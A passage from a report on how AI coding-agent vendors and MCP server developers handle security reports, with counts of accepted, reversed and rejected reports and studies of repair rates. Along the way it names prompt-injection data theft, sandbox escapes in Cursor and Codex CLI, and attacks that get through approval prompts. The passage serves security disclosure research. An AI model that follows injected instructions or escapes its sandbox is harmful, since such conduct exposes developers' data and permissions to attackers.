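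Google also seems to have classified one kind of data leak as both intended behaviour and a known issue. According to Willison, a researcher known as P1njc70r said in November 2025 that he had reported data theft through images in Antigravity and that Google had called it intended behaviour. But Google included data theft through prompt injection in its public list of known issues and said there that it was working on fixes. Google may have changed its mind, but a researcher who was told the behaviour was intended would have had no reason to expect a fix.

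### Which flaws vendors usually accept

Vendors are most likely to accept a report when a protection they built fails because of an error in its code. Both CVEs in *Takedown* were for hosts that failed to detect a second command hidden inside an approved one. Cursor's sandbox flaws and OpenAI's mistake over "git show" are similar. Such errors are easier to reproduce and fix than a model's behaviour.

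The reports vendors reject tend to involve a user's choice to trust the folder, approve the edit, change a setting or ignore a warning in the documentation. These attacks can do as much damage as those in accepted reports. SymJack and DuneSlide could both give an attacker the developer's full permissions, but SymJack passed through an approval prompt, while DuneSlide broke a sandbox.

Vendors can respond differently to similar errors. Before the "git show" flaw, OpenAI had dealt with another sandbox escape in Codex CLI that let the model choose the folder that set the limits of its own sandbox. The DuneSlide report described almost the same mistake in Cursor, but Cursor at first rejected the report because the attacker's text arrived through MCP.

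### How often vendors reverse a rejection

In four disputes, the vendor or its bounty platform eventually reopened the report or changed its classification: Cursor on DuneSlide, HackerOne on Mindgard's git.exe report, GitHub on Comment and Control, and Anthropic on Wunderwuzzi's data theft report.

Pillar's "git show" report also nearly stalled, because the model refused the injected instruction when Bugcrowd's staff tried to reproduce the attack. Fogel sent a video of a successful attack, and Bugcrowd passed the report to OpenAI a week later.

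At least nine rejections still stood in the finders' latest accounts. Anthropic made three of them (GhostApproval, SymJack and the VS Code extension) and OpenAI made three (SymJack, Cymulate's findings and the Zero Day Initiative's February report). Google also rejected SymJack, Cursor rejected Cymulate's findings, and GitHub rejected a report on Copilot CLI in autopilot. Four reversals and nine standing rejections are too small and selective a sample to calculate a reversal rate, but they show that a first rejection is worth challenging. In three of the four reversals, the finder had reached different staff, supplied new evidence or persuaded the platform to test the flaw again.

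A vendor may also change its product without reflecting this in the report's label, so counting labels would miss some repairs. Anthropic added symlink warnings to Claude Code without withdrawing its rejection of GhostApproval, and Cursor fixed the pre-trust flaw before closing the report as Informative.

### How developers of MCP servers respond

Many MCP servers come from small teams or individuals without a security department. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, studied 53 vulnerabilities in 45 open-source MCP servers. They found 35 through CVE records and 18 by reading public issue reports on GitHub. They sorted the developers' reactions into four classes:

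| Reaction | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-priority repair | 33 | 62.3% |
| Low-priority repair | 8 | 15.1% |
| Reply but no repair | 9 | 17.0% |
| No response | 3 | 5.7% |

Developers attempted a repair in 41 of the 53 cases (77%). Four of these repairs left the flaw exploitable, so 37 cases (70%) had a working fix. One patch, for CVE-2025-5276, was meant to stop a web page converter from fetching private addresses, but a user pointed out that its address check had the same gaps as the project it came from. The repairs were often large, averaging about 204 changed lines across three files.

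Repairs took an average of 37.3 days, and flaws still without a fix when data collection ended had been public for an average of 92.3 days. Shi and colleagues counted both from the first public report, so the figures exclude any time a flaw spent in private disclosure.

The 77% for MCP flaws and the 44% for coding agents measure different things. Most of the MCP flaws had received a CVE before they entered the study, so someone had already accepted them as vulnerabilities, whereas the coding agent figure includes reports that vendors rejected. The MCP flaws were also mostly familiar programming errors. Just over half were command injections, in which a server passes outside text to the operating system as a command, and few developers would call that intended behaviour.

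He, Patel and Wang (2026) show in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* how strongly the choice of records affects the results. They began with 119 CVE records that mentioned MCP and kept 24. Most of the excluded records used "MCP" to mean something else, such as computer chips, but the researchers also removed records that the CVE Program had rejected and those with incomplete or unconfirmed information.

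Of the remaining 24, 21 (87.5%) were rated Critical or High, and 18 involved poor input checking. These figures cover confirmed flaws in MCP software, so they can't show how many reports developers rejected. They are also little help in measuring speed, because many of the records give only a year.

### Which reports never become public

The published cases probably make vendors look less responsive than they are. Researchers have less reason to write about a report that led to a quick fix and a bounty than about one that sat unanswered for months. Vendors also fix some flaws without announcing it, as may have happened with the change to Antigravity's .vscode folder.

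Other omissions favour vendors. HackerOne's default disclosure rule does not cover rejected reports, and some bounty programmes forbid finders to discuss them. A finder who accepts the vendor's reasoning, or who needs to keep access to the programme, may never publish. *Takedown* left out its rejected reports even though it studied the security of these products.

Many private rejections are probably correct, since GitHub has complained of a sharp rise in reports with no real security impact. Vendors may reject a much larger share of all reports than of published ones and still be right most of the time. Users most need to know how often vendors reject reports of serious flaws, but nobody outside the companies can calculate this without seeing the rejected reports.

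Most of the finders also have something to sell. Pillar's summary describes its endpoint product, which watches for programs that run files an agent has written. Most of Pillar's findings involve this weakness, so it has a reason to choose flaws that fit the product and to describe them as an industry-wide failure. That incentive matters less for dates, version numbers and CVE identifiers, which vendors and rival researchers can check. Pillar also published Google's reasons for the downgrades and the settings its attack on the macOS sandbox needed, both of which weaken its case.
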